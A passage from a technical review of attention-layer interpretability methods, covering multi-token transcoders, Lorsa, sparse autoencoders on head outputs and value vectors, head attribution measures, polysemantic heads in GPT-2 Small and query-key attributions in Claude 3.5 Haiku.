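Jermyn and colleagues regard the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition, especially because MTCs combine attention patterns the same way Anthropic's toy model with five units in two heads does. The resemblance adds little evidence, since the researchers chose the form of both. Luger and colleagues, from the same team, wrote a year later that it isn't clear whether such toy models capture anything that occurs in real heads.

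Other decompositions give some support for this. In work by He and colleagues, about 25% of Lorsa heads were spread over several original heads. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every query and key piece had weight in more than one head, though they consider this weak evidence on its own because it doesn't show what the pieces compute.

Fixing Lorsa's queries and keys to the original ones increases reconstruction error only slightly. This is compatible with the evidence that units need combinations of heads, even though learning new patterns might have helped more if they do. Reconstruction error often falls slowly as L0 rises, so a small difference in error at equal L0 can correspond to a large difference in L0 at equal error. A new softmax pattern also can't represent every mixture that an MTC can, because its weights can't be negative.

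### Whether "where" and "what" belong together

An MTC learns what information to move and how to move it at the same time, which is only worthwhile if the two depend on each other. Suppose a layer moves the fact that a noun is plural to a later verb through head 1 and to a later pronoun through head 2, and writes something different in each place. An SAE that describes the noun needs only one "plural" feature. If that feature has one loading vector and one output direction, they would have to work for both the verb and the pronoun. An MTC can learn two features that read the same property but move it differently.

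Jermyn and colleagues tested this against two baselines. For the first, they took ordinary SAE features, moved each one through whichever head moved it most in a given text, and compared the results with MTC features on the same texts. The MTC features looked slightly cleaner. The SAE features were at a disadvantage because they could use only one head at a time, but they had the advantage of being able to change heads from text to text, which MTC features can't do. Jermyn and colleagues did not compare MTC features with SAE features moved through all the heads. They call the result weak evidence that "where" and "what" are coupled.

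The second baseline, which gave quantitative results, used one encoder with two decoders. The first decoder reconstructed the encoder's input, as in an ordinary SAE. The second used the same features to predict the layer's output, moving each feature through a single head. The encoder was trained only on the SAE objective, so the movement task had no influence on which features it learned. This baseline was compared with single-head MTCs, whose encoders were trained on the movement task itself.

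The features from the shared encoder were much harder to interpret. Many attended broadly or had several unrelated meanings once a head moved them. Their reconstructions were slightly better than those of the single-head MTCs at very low L0, where both had high error. At higher L0, they were about as good or substantially worse.

The result at higher L0 fits the idea of coupling, but the SAE may also do worse because it spends features on information that this layer never moves. An SAE has to describe everything in the residual stream, so it could have this disadvantage even if the choice of destination doesn't depend on what is moving. A baseline that learned which information the layer moves, without access to the attention patterns, could separate the two explanations. Both models in the second comparison used one head per feature, so that comparison doesn't show how much coupling matters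 when a feature can combine heads.

### How many dimensions a unit moves

Each MTC feature moves a single number, so an MTC has to split a unit that moves more than one number into several features with nearly the same head loading vector. In principle, a group of 50 such features could represent one unit whose OV circuit has up to 50 dimensions.

The induction features formed tight groups, with loadings mainly on known induction heads. Jermyn and colleagues also found a group that helps to locate the current token within a sentence or clause, another that probably helps to predict delimiters, and a third that performs induction in code.

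The researchers expected the groups of loading vectors to be either small or large. Skip-trigrams need only one dimension and should produce many small groups, while induction and other kinds of copying need many dimensions and should produce a few large ones. To check, they sorted the loading vectors with k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, and varied that number over many orders of magnitude. Each time, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with many small clusters, fewer large ones and no gap in between.

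Jermyn and colleagues conclude that attention units may form a continuum. Some induction units might copy a large part of the residual stream and others a small part, and some units similar to skip-trigrams might move two or three dimensions instead of one.

The evidence for a continuum is indirect. K-means assigns every point to a cluster, so it could produce clusters of many sizes even from data with no natural groups. The number of features in a cluster can also differ from the number of dimensions they write to. Ten features with almost parallel output directions write to roughly one dimension, and a larger dictionary might split the same unit into twenty features. Measuring the rank of each cluster's encoder and decoder directions would be a more direct test. The power law is evidence against two sharply separated classes of unit, at least in these dictionaries, but it doesn't give the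 dimension of any particular unit.

The rank of attention units was still an open question in May 2026. Luger and colleagues suggested that most units might have a rank between 2 and 6, but that some might need nearly the full dimension of a head. Jermyn and colleagues had already proposed MTCs whose features move different numbers of dimensions, like a layer with heads of different sizes.

### Dictionaries of value vectors

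Clustering could give a blurred picture if units also extend over several layers, because each MTC covers only one. To look across layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on value vectors. At each source token, they joined the value vectors of all the heads into one vector,

$$v_j = [v_j^1, \dots, v_j^H],$$

and trained an SAE to reconstruct it. Such a dictionary describes what the heads would move from a token if they attended to it. It contains nothing about where the information goes. The values at "Mary" may include a feature for the name even in a text where no later token attends to "Mary", and training penalises errors there as much as anywhere else.

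Value vectors alone are therefore a poor basis for explaining a layer's behaviour, but they are easy to join across layers because every layer has a value vector for each source token.

Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on values from layer 4 of the 18-layer model, one on values from layer 10, and one on values from both layers. They chose the layers with the clearest induction heads. They compared the two-layer SAE with the two single-layer SAEs, whose L0s they added together. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, the two-layer SAE needed about half the L0 at equal error. At equal L0, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that attention units span layers.

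### What halving the L0 can establish

The saving could come from information that simply stays in the residual stream. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at layer 4 and $x'_j$ for the one at layer 10, which is $x_j$ plus everything that the layers in between have added. If $x_j$ contains a direction $u$ and nothing removes it, $x'_j$ contains it too. Its contribution to the joined values is

$$\bigl[\,W_V\, u,\; W'_V\, u\,\bigr],$$

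where $W_V$ and $W'_V$ are the value matrices of the two layers, with the normalisation left out. The two-layer SAE can describe this with one feature. The single-layer SAEs need one each, so the combined L0 is twice as high even if the two layers use the information for unrelated purposes.

Shi and colleagues distinguish between features that several layers form jointly and persistent directions that separate dictionaries can learn again at every layer. If a share $s$ of the active features in two layers occurs in both, merging the duplicates multiplies the combined L0 by $1 - s/2$. Persistence alone would explain a halving of L0 only if nearly all the active features occurred in both layers.

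The choice of layers makes a large overlap more likely. Induction heads in both layers have to read the identity of the token they copy, and that information may be much the same at layer 4 and layer 10. Layers with less similar heads might overlap less.

The way Jermyn and colleagues combined the errors may also exaggerate the advantage. They added the normalised errors of the single-layer SAEs and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If the normalised error is squared error divided by variance, and both layers have the same variance, the error on the joined vector is the average of the two errors, so the divisor should be 2. Two SAEs with an error of 0.5 each would then have a joint error of 0.5, but dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.71.

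Unless the normalisation already corrects for this, the rule inflates the single-layer error by 41%. If the difference of 0.3 is absolute, the rule would account for all of it only if the single-layer errors were about 0.72. If it is a proportion, the rule alone would produce a difference of about 0.29, which is $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$. The L0 comparison depends on the same rule, since a higher target error lets the two-layer SAE use fewer features.

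The experiment is fairly good evidence that one dictionary can serve two layers efficiently, but weak evidence that any unit is spread across them. A feature that neither layer's values identify alone would be more convincing. The team's cross-layer dictionaries for attention outputs, which also reconstructed better at equal sparsity, are somewhat more relevant. An attention output contains only what its own layer adds, so information doesn't appear in two layers' outputs merely because it persists between layers. But two layers may still write the same information independently.

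Jermyn and colleagues also repeated the clustering with a two-layer value SAE. They used the norm of each feature's decoder block for a head as that head's loading, and again found a power law without separate classes. This makes it less likely that they had missed such classes by looking at only one layer. But norms are always positive and don't reflect what the output projection does to a value, so these loadings describe movement more crudely than an MTC's do.

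### Multi-token transcoders in attribution graphs

If some units span layers, a single-layer MTC can capture only part of them. He and colleagues note the same limit for Lorsa. Jermyn and colleagues considered extending MTCs to several layers, so that one kind of dictionary could replace both the cross-layer transcoders and the attention output SAEs in their attribution graphs.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents the team's next method, designed to identify which heads carry each link in an attribution graph. When only the MLPs have transcoders, information can pass through a chain of heads between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, it can go through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, which makes $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, routes across ten layers. MTC features avoid this problem because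 the heads of a single layer carry each one.

Kamath and colleagues tried MTCs and attention output SAEs for this purpose, but errors from both accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer and dominated the graphs. They instead used SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer, which also limit each link to one layer of heads. This setup lacks the linear links through MLPs that transcoders provide, so an explanation of one prompt may not apply to others.

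## How the learned units map onto the original heads

Every feature of a multi-token transcoder (MTC) comes with a list of the heads that carry it. SAE features and Lorsa heads don't, so researchers have to work out which original heads they come from. One unit may draw on several heads, and one head may contribute to several unrelated units. The evidence on both points comes from different models and measures, which don't always agree.

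### Attribution from decoder weights

In the SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on concatenated head outputs, each feature direction $d_k$ has one block of entries per head, $d_k^h$. Their weight-based head attribution divides the length of one head's block by the summed lengths of all the blocks:

$$s_{kh} = \frac{\lVert d_k^h \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_k^{h'} \rVert}.$$

The score depends only on the weights, so a researcher can rank every feature for every head without running the model.

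Suppose a layer has three heads and a feature's blocks have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The lengths add up to 1.4, so the heads get shares of 57%, 43% and 0%. Squared lengths would be equally reasonable, since the whole direction has length 1 and so the squares add up to 1. They give shares of 64%, 36% and 0%. The choice can change which features are assigned to a head. Kissane and colleagues required a score of at least 0.6 when they collected the features of an induction head in GELU-2L. The first head in this example would miss that threshold with plain lengths but pass it with squared ones.

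Using plain lengths instead of squared lengths also makes features look more widely distributed across heads. If a unit-length feature has a block of length 0.9 in one of 12 heads and the other 11 heads share the remaining squared length equally, the main head has 81% of the squared length. Its score is only 38%, because the other 11 blocks are each about 0.13 long and their lengths add up to about 1.45.

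The blocks describe what the dictionary reconstructs when the feature is active, which may differ from what activated it. Suppose head 2 outputs nearly the same vector whenever head 1 detects a question. Training tends to give the feature a block for head 2, since this improves the reconstruction, even if the encoder uses only head 1's output. The score also leaves out the output projection, which may shrink a long block to almost nothing or make two blocks cancel.

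Direct feature attribution (DFA) avoids the first of these problems because it uses the encoder, but its result depends on the prompt. A feature might receive 2.6 from head 1 and 0.5 from head 2 on one prompt, but 0.4 and 2.7 on another. The feature is equally active both times, yet head 1's share falls from 84% to 13%. A weight-based score for head 1 would be the same on both prompts, say 57%, and describe neither well. Jermyn and colleagues noted that the heads that contribute to an SAE feature do vary in this way.

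### Splitting a Lorsa head's output

A Lorsa head writes directly to the residual stream, where the original heads' outputs have already been added together. It has no blocks to measure, so He and colleagues compare outputs instead. At a given token, let $o^h$ be the output of original head $h$ after the output projection, and $u^m$ the output of Lorsa head $m$. They express each original head's output as a combination of the Lorsa outputs:

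$$o^h \approx \sum_m c_{hm}\, u^m.$$

The coefficient $c_{hm}$ is the contribution of original head $h$ to Lorsa head $m$. Summing the left side over all original heads gives the layer's output, which is approximately the sum of all the $u^m$. The coefficients for each Lorsa head therefore add up to about 1 and can serve as the original heads' shares of it.

This is called an oblique projection because the Lorsa outputs are generally not perpendicular. Suppose two Lorsa heads write $u^1 = (1, 0)$ and $u^2 = (1, 1)$, while two original heads write

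$$o^A = (1.5,\, 0.5) = 1 \cdot u^1 + 0.5 \cdot u^2, \qquad o^B = (0.5,\, 0.5) = 0 \cdot u^1 + 0.5 \cdot u^2.$$

Lorsa head 1 comes entirely from A, and Lorsa head 2 comes equally from A and B. A perpendicular projection onto $u^1$ would give shares of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, which add up to 2. B would get a share of Lorsa head 1 only because $u^2$ points partly in the same direction as $u^1$.

He and colleagues also project in the other direction, from each Lorsa head's output onto the original heads' outputs, and average the results over more than a million tokens. This gives each Lorsa head a single set of shares, but it can hide variation between tokens. A Lorsa head that comes from original head A on half of its tokens and from original head B on the other half would appear to come from both on every token.

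Cancellation causes a different problem, because the coefficients are no longer shares in the ordinary sense. In the earlier subtraction example, two heads write 3 and −2.5 along the same direction, so the layer adds only 0.5. If one Lorsa head writes this 0.5, the coefficients are 6 and −5. They add up to 1, but one is greater than 1 and the other is negative.

### What a head loading vector measures

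The head loading vector of an MTC feature needs no such calculation, since it is part of the model. But it contains the weights on the heads' attention patterns, not the amounts that the heads move. Suppose a feature has loadings of 0.9 on head 1 and 0.3 on head 2 and is active at one source token with strength 2. If head 1 puts 0.1 of its attention there and head 2 puts 0.8, they carry

$$0.9 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.18 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 2 = 0.48.$$

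The head with the smaller loading carries more than twice as much.

Loadings can also be arbitrary when two heads have nearly the same attention pattern. Loadings of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) would then give almost the same result, so training may produce any of them. An SAE trained on $z$ could still distinguish these heads if they move different information. An MTC replaces the original OV circuits with its own encoder and decoder, so a feature may use a head's pattern to move something that the head never reads.

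| Measure | What it compares | Depends on the prompt? | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based score | Lengths of decoder blocks | No | The output projection shrinks or cancels blocks |
| DFA by head | Contributions to an SAE feature's activation | Yes | One prompt is not typical of others |
| Oblique projection | Outputs of Lorsa heads and original heads | Yes, then averaged | A unit uses different heads on different tokens, or heads cancel |
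| Head loading vector | Weights on attention patterns | No | Several heads have similar patterns |

None of these measures is causal, so testing whether a unit depends on a head still requires ablating the head's contribution and measuring the effect on the unit.

### How many heads one unit uses

He et al. applied their method to all the Lorsa heads they trained on Pythia-160M and counted how many original heads it takes for the combined contributions to each Lorsa head to exceed 90%. About half of the Lorsa heads need only one original head, a quarter need two, an eighth need three and the remaining eighth need more. They found no clear trend across layers.

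The preprint gives inconsistent figures for the share of Lorsa heads that are superpositions of several original heads. The appendix, which contains this breakdown, gives roughly half, while the main text gives about 25%. The lower figure might cover only units that need three or more heads, which do make up a quarter, but the main text doesn't define it that way. The abstract of the He and colleagues paper at ICLR 2026 mentions the comparison with original heads without giving a figure, and an online summary of the version presented there repeats the 25%. Half is the better figure for units that need more than one head, because it follows from a stated rule and a full distribution.

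The rule is fairly strict about what counts as a single-head unit. A unit that gets 88% of its output from one head and 6% from each of two others counts as needing two heads, the same as a unit split equally between two. Some of the units in the second group may therefore belong mainly to one head. But the rule could miss the clearest cases of attention superposition. If a unit has coefficients of 6 for head A and −5 for head B, head A alone exceeds 90% of the total, so the unit would count as single-head. Using absolute values would give shares of 55% and 45%, and the unit would count as needing two heads. He and colleagues don't specify how they treat negative coefficients.

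One example from He and colleagues is a Lorsa head that performs induction for the word "you". It is divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. Both are induction heads, but their overall importance for induction differs greatly. When they measured each head's effect with path patching, head 5.0 scored 4.00, the highest in the model, and head 5.7 scored 0.62.

Two heads can contribute equally to one Lorsa head even though their path patching scores differ, because the scores measure induction in general and the Lorsa head covers only the word "you". The equal contributions don't establish superposition, since the two heads may be redundant for that word.

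He and colleagues ask why some attention units, such as induction, sit mostly in one head while others are spread across several. Their example suggests that the answer may depend on how finely the behaviour is divided. In Pythia-160M, head 5.0 dominates induction as a whole, but not the part of it in their example.

### How many roles one head has

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they inspected the texts that activate the ten features with the highest weight-based scores and judged whether those features had a common theme.

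| Top ten features | Heads | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 10% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 3% |
| Several roles | 118 | 82% |

Only the 14 heads in the first row might have a single role. The estimate that about 90% of heads are polysemantic includes all the others, even eight with only one or two features that don't fit their main role. Treating those eight as single-role would lower the estimate to about 85%.

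Kissane and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second role, but ten related features can't rule out another role further down the list. This assumes that the unrelated features are real and that the annotator recognised every common theme. But an SAE can learn misleading features, and a theme may be too abstract to notice in a small sample. For example, the top ten features of head 5.10 all respond to the context and promote related words. The annotator classified the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues note that it could also count as a general "context" head.

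The survey recovered heads that researchers already knew about. All ten features of head 4.11 indicated a previous-token head, and eight of the ten for head 3.0 indicated a duplicate-token head. It also suggested new types, such as head 8.1, which copies prepositions like "with" and "from" from earlier in the text. The features became more abstract towards the middle layers and more grammatical again at the end. Layers 0 to 3 mostly had features for single tokens, word pairs and other simple patterns, while layer 9 had features for some of the most complex concepts.

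Kissane and colleagues tested head 10.2 without an SAE to check that polysemanticity wasn't just a product of the dictionary. The head's top features had suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as in a list of captions that runs from "Image 2/8" to "Image 5/8". They had also suggested an unrelated job, predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a web address, for example after "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers built artificial prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

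This is good evidence that the head has at least two roles, but not that those roles are in superposition. The check covers only one of 144 heads.

A more basic limit of the survey is that ranking by weight-based score favours features that belong almost exclusively to one head, whether or not they matter much to the model. If a head acts mostly in combination with other heads, its top ten may consist of minor features specific to it. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a head's part in attention superposition. They also warn that a head's most prominent role may crowd its other roles out of the top ten.

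The survey found that most heads appear to have more than one role, and it described many of those roles. He and colleagues cite an earlier write-up of the survey as a failure to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads, which is a different and much more pessimistic result.

### Two induction heads with different requirements

The survey also helped explain why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B. A head can predict C by matching only B, which Kissane and colleagues call short-prefix induction. Long-prefix induction requires at least two matching tokens, here A and B.

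The top features of head 5.1 mostly activated on long matches, which suggested that heads 5.1 and 5.5 need matches of different lengths. Kissane and colleagues then tested this without the SAE, using the induction score, which is a head's average attention to the token that induction would predict next. On random repeated tokens, head 5.5 scored about 0.7 when only one token matched. Head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 with one matching token, but its score rose to more than 0.7 with longer matches.

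They also tested real passages with long matches, replacing A in the second A B with a random token so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, which means it almost completely stopped attending to C. Head 5.5 kept an average score of 0.43.

Two further measurements support this finding. Head 5.1's direct effect on the score of the correct next token rises sharply once the match is longer than one token, while head 5.5's stays fairly constant. Kissane and colleagues also examined the places in a random sample of training text where each head attended strongly to some token. In those places, head 5.1 was mostly following long matches and head 5.5 mostly short ones.

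The hypothesis of a division of labour between the induction heads in GPT-2 Small came from the features, and the four tests make it one of the better-supported findings from attention SAEs. But it may not apply to other models. Kissane and colleagues cite an earlier study of a two-layer model in which both induction heads used long prefixes.

A feature's sources could also change from prompt to prompt. A feature that read the predicted token from both of these heads would draw mainly on head 5.5 after a short match and on both heads after a long one. Its average shares would suggest that it always needs both heads, and would hide the main difference between them, which is when each one attends.

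### When a head is still a fair unit

In the Lorsa counts, half of the units each come from a single head, while in the survey, 90% of heads have several roles. Both results could be right, because a head with 50 unrelated units of its own would be highly polysemantic even though each unit came from that head alone. The results come from different models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small, so combining them into one estimate would be risky. Together they suggest that a unit often comes from one head but rarely accounts for everything that head does.

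*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the query and key weights of one layer in a four-layer language model into simple pieces and examines which heads each pair of pieces affects. One pair directs attention from verbs such as "is" and "seems" back to the word "it". Its effect is strongest in head 3, weak in head 5 and almost absent in the other four heads. Another pair in the same layer directs attention to punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries in the text. It contributes to most of the heads, some of which attend to boundaries only a few tokens back, while head 4 attends to boundaries much further back.

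Head 3 is therefore a reasonable unit for studying the connection between "it" and a later verb. Studying attention to boundaries requires looking at several heads, because any single head would show only some of the distances. Head 3 also appears to attend to certain boundary tokens, so even a correct account of how it links "it" to a later verb would describe only part of what the head does.

How well a single label describes a head also depends on the text. On prompts that only involve copying digits, a researcher can treat head 10.2 as a digit-copying head, since its role in predicting web addresses has little effect there. This helps explain how studies of narrow tasks could describe circuits in terms of heads even though most heads have other roles elsewhere. The same label would fail on ordinary web text, and ablating the head to stop digit copying would also damage its predictions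 of web addresses.

A head is a reasonable unit for studying a particular behaviour if it supplies nearly all of the relevant features on the prompts being studied, and if ablating it removes the behaviour without other heads compensating. In GELU-2L, the induction head behind the "board" feature meets the first condition, but no single head does for the "Which" feature. Describing everything a head does requires a much stricter test, and the 14 candidates in GPT-2 Small have passed only a weak version of it.

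## Explaining why attention goes where it does

Knowing which heads carry a unit doesn't explain why those heads attended to one token instead of another. SAEs on head outputs, multi-token transcoders and dictionaries of value vectors all take the attention pattern as given, as do Anthropic's original attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*.

The original graphs can leave out the most important step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph for this prompt has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the prediction. This shows that the model copied the name, but not how it found it. Kamath and colleagues call the original graphs useless for many prompts because of this gap.

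### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The attention pattern comes from scores, and scores are easier to split than patterns. With the source token held fixed, a score is linear in the residual stream at the destination, and the reverse is also true. Suppose an SAE describes the residual stream at every token as a sum of features, a bias and an error:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + b + \varepsilon_i.$$

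Putting this into the score for both tokens and multiplying out gives

$$\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^h\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \sum_{a,c} f_a(x_i)\, f_c(x_j)\, \frac{d_a^{\top} W_{QK}^h\, d_c}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

Each term in the sum pairs a query feature $a$ at the destination with a key feature $c$ at the source. The fraction depends only on the weights, so it measures how strongly the head matches these two features on any prompt. The two activations determine how much that match contributes to the sum for the current prompt.

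Kamath and colleagues give an example with two matches in the same heads. They changed "Aunt Sally" to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The table uses made-up numbers to show how one head's score for "Sue" might split. If the "Mary" feature has an activation of 2, the "follows Mary" feature has an activation of 1.5, and the head matches them with strength 1, the pair contributes 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 to the score.

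| Query side, at the last "Mary" | Key feature "follows Mary" | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 1.6 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.5 |

The total is 5.5, most of which comes from two separate matches. Mixed pairs such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle" contribute little. The table has rank 2, whereas a table with only one match would have rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern of separate matches in the real heads, along with several other kinds of match. One was between the query-side bias and general features for names, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names whatever the query.

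How much a contribution changes the attention pattern depends on the other tokens' scores, because the softmax compares scores. Suppose the only other source token has a score of 4. "Sue" then gets 82% of the attention, and removing the contribution of 3 would reduce this to 18%. If the other token's score were −2, the same removal would only reduce the share from 99.9% to 98.9%. Leaving normalisation aside, even a large term has no effect if it involves the key-side bias, because it adds the same amount to every source token's score and cancels out in the softmax.

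An analyst therefore has to compare the terms at several source tokens, including negative terms that keep attention away from a token. Kamath and colleagues can calculate all these terms but have no automatic way to pick out the important negative ones. Rotary position encodings complicate the analysis further by changing the matrix between query and key according to the distance between the tokens. As a result, position affects the score even if no feature represents it.

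### Query-key attributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions. To use them in an attribution graph, they also had to find out which heads carry each edge. Their residual-stream SAEs at every layer serve both purposes, because they supply the features for the scores and limit each edge to one layer of heads. An edge between a source feature $s$ at token $j$ and a target feature $t$ at token $i$ in the next layer has a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. Head $h$ contributes

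$$f_s\, f_t\, \bigl(d_t^{\top} W_{OV}^h\, d_s\bigr)\, A_{ij}^h$$

to the attention part. Kamath and colleagues call these amounts head loadings. Unlike the head loading vector of a multi-token transcoder, they vary from prompt to prompt. A reader can pick an edge, find the heads that carry most of it and look up the feature pairs behind their scores.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, this method recovers both steps of induction. First, a set of heads moves information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates features for "the last token was Aunt". These heads match features for first names on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. Later, other heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. A textbook induction head matches the repeated token itself, so the model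 seems to rely on meaning more than the textbook account suggests. Kamath and colleagues didn't examine the role of position, which probably matters when a text contains several names with titles.

They tested the second step by changing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where they entered the QK circuits of the chosen heads, which left the information those heads could move unchanged. Removing the features stopped the induction completely, and the model predicted common names for aunts instead. The test required changing about 3 to 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention patterns of the other heads were frozen, which suggests that later heads normally compensate when the chosen ones stop attending.

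The method also helped with a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not explain the reversal. A limited set of heads carried these edges, and "opposite" features on the query side contributed to those heads' attention scores. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features, the model predicted "petit" itself or synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

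For multiple-choice questions, the heads that select an option match the query with "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of this match comes from the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Features for a multiple-choice context strengthen this tendency. Experiments that moved the "correct answer" features from one option to another supported this explanation. But the analysis only partly traces how the model identifies the correct answer. When asked what year the Second World War ended, the model marks "1945" as correct using features for that date and for the end of the war, but error terms hide how it combines them.

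In yes-or-no questions such as whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. They call these concordance and discordance heads. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention scores of the first group and lowers those of the second, while "red" and "banana" does the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

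The same heads appear to check "18+5=23". When they attend from "23" to the second number, a query feature for numbers that increase in steps of 5 matches a 5 but conflicts with a 6. The heads can apparently detect a wrong sum without calculating the right one, but it is still unclear what information their OV circuits use to indicate whether the sum is correct.

These interventions are good evidence that the feature pairs influence attention, because Kamath and colleagues changed the QK circuits and measured the effect on the answer. But they studied only one model, on a handful of prompts they selected.

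### One partner per feature

Listing every pair is a brute-force approach, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. If 50 features are active at each of two tokens, they form 2,500 pairs. Jermyn and colleagues had already described a more economical design, QK diagonalization, in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature. In its simplest form, the reconstructed score is

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_k g_k(q_i)\, g'_k(k_j),$$

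where $g_k$ and $g'_k$ are the activations of the two partners, which separate encoders compute from the head's query and key vectors. A softmax turns the reconstructed scores into an attention pattern. Training minimises the squared difference between this pattern and the original one, with penalties that keep the features sparse.

Each feature in this version has rank 1, because it multiplies one number from the query by one from the key. In the "Aunt Mary" example, one feature could match "Mary" with "follows Mary" and another could match the two features for aunts and uncles. The bias would need a third.

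The singular value decomposition (SVD) already splits $W_{QK}$ into products of this kind. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites work that used it to find channels for position and content. But the SVD gives at most as many products as the head has dimensions, and typically nearly all of them are nonzero for any pair of tokens. Jermyn and colleagues wanted a larger set of products with far fewer active at once. An L0 close to the head's dimension would be little improvement, since the original score is already a sum of that many products.

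They struggled to achieve this with rank-1 features. They judged that a faithful match requires a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, which was hard to reach with an L0 well below the head's dimension. In almost every variation, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, however large the dictionary was. When they trained on one head at a time, the other features were mostly dead or very rarely active. When they trained on all the heads in a layer together, the other features were active but tended to cancel out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them.

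The induction features were often interpretable and more complex than simple token matching. Some performed induction on surnames, some on syllables that start with C or K, and some on words for directions. Induction may suit the design particularly well, because "the current token is X" pairs naturally with "the previous token was X". A head that checks whether a colour fits an object could need many rank-1 features, because it has to match each colour with many objects.

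Jermyn and colleagues found the result puzzling and could not rule out a training problem, but they suspected that a reasonable number of rank-1 features cannot describe how patterns form. They moved on to features that compare several dimensions at once. Two other findings support this suspicion. Lorsa's reconstructions got worse when its QK circuits were narrower than those of the original heads, and the real "Aunt Mary" attributions have a rank of at least 2. None of these results shows how many dimensions a typical unit needs.

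### Splitting the query and key weights

Another option is to split the weights that produce queries and keys. Bushnaq and colleagues write every weight matrix of their small language model as a sum of rank-1 pieces plus a small remainder. A query piece $c$ reads one direction $r_c$ of the residual stream and writes one vector $w_c$, which has a block $w_c^h$ for each head. A key piece $e$ does the same with $r'_e$ and $w'_e$. Ignoring the remainder, scaling and position encoding, the score in head $h$ becomes

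$$\sum_{c,e} (r_c \cdot x_i)\,\bigl(w_c^h \cdot w'^{\,h}_e\bigr)\,(r'_e \cdot x_j).$$

This split has the same form as the one into SAE features, but its units come from the model's own weights. The middle factor gives the strength of each pair of query and key pieces in each head, so one pair can describe an attention rule that several heads share. In the pair that directs attention from verbs such as "is" back to "it", the query piece also interacts with a second key piece, which has largely the same role as the first.

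The model uses about 205 of roughly 10,000 live pieces per token, counting its MLPs as well as its attention layers. Keeping only the pieces the method identifies as important raises the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold, which the original model had reached after 8 to 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces to ablate. Ablating the combinations from a short search did fairly little damage, but a longer search found combinations that destroyed the model's predictions. The pieces are therefore a useful guide to how attention patterns form, though they miss part of what the weights do.

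*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes ACC++, a method for extracting low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. The method uses a single run of the model and needs no trained pieces or dictionary. It explains one prompt at a time, whereas the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues train are the same for every prompt.

### Replacing every layer

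Lorsa heads have their own queries and keys, so the split into feature pairs can also explain their attention. He et al. (2025) applied it to the Pythia-160M head that performs induction for "you". The score comes mainly from query-side features for the current token, such as "thank" or "with". The key-side features are for the same word as the previous token and for "you" as the current token. If "thank you" has appeared before, the head can attend from a later "thank" to the earlier "you".

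The features in that analysis came from separately trained SAEs. If every attention layer and MLP has a sparse replacement, the replacements can supply the features themselves. The residual stream at any layer is then the token's embedding plus everything that earlier Lorsa heads and MLP features have written, along with biases and errors:

$$x_i = \text{embedding}_i + \sum_n a_n(i)\, w_n + \text{biases} + \text{errors}.$$

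Here $a_n(i)$ is the activation of unit $n$ at token $i$ and $w_n$ is the direction it writes. Substituting this sum into a Lorsa head's score lets us trace the head's attention back to specific earlier units.

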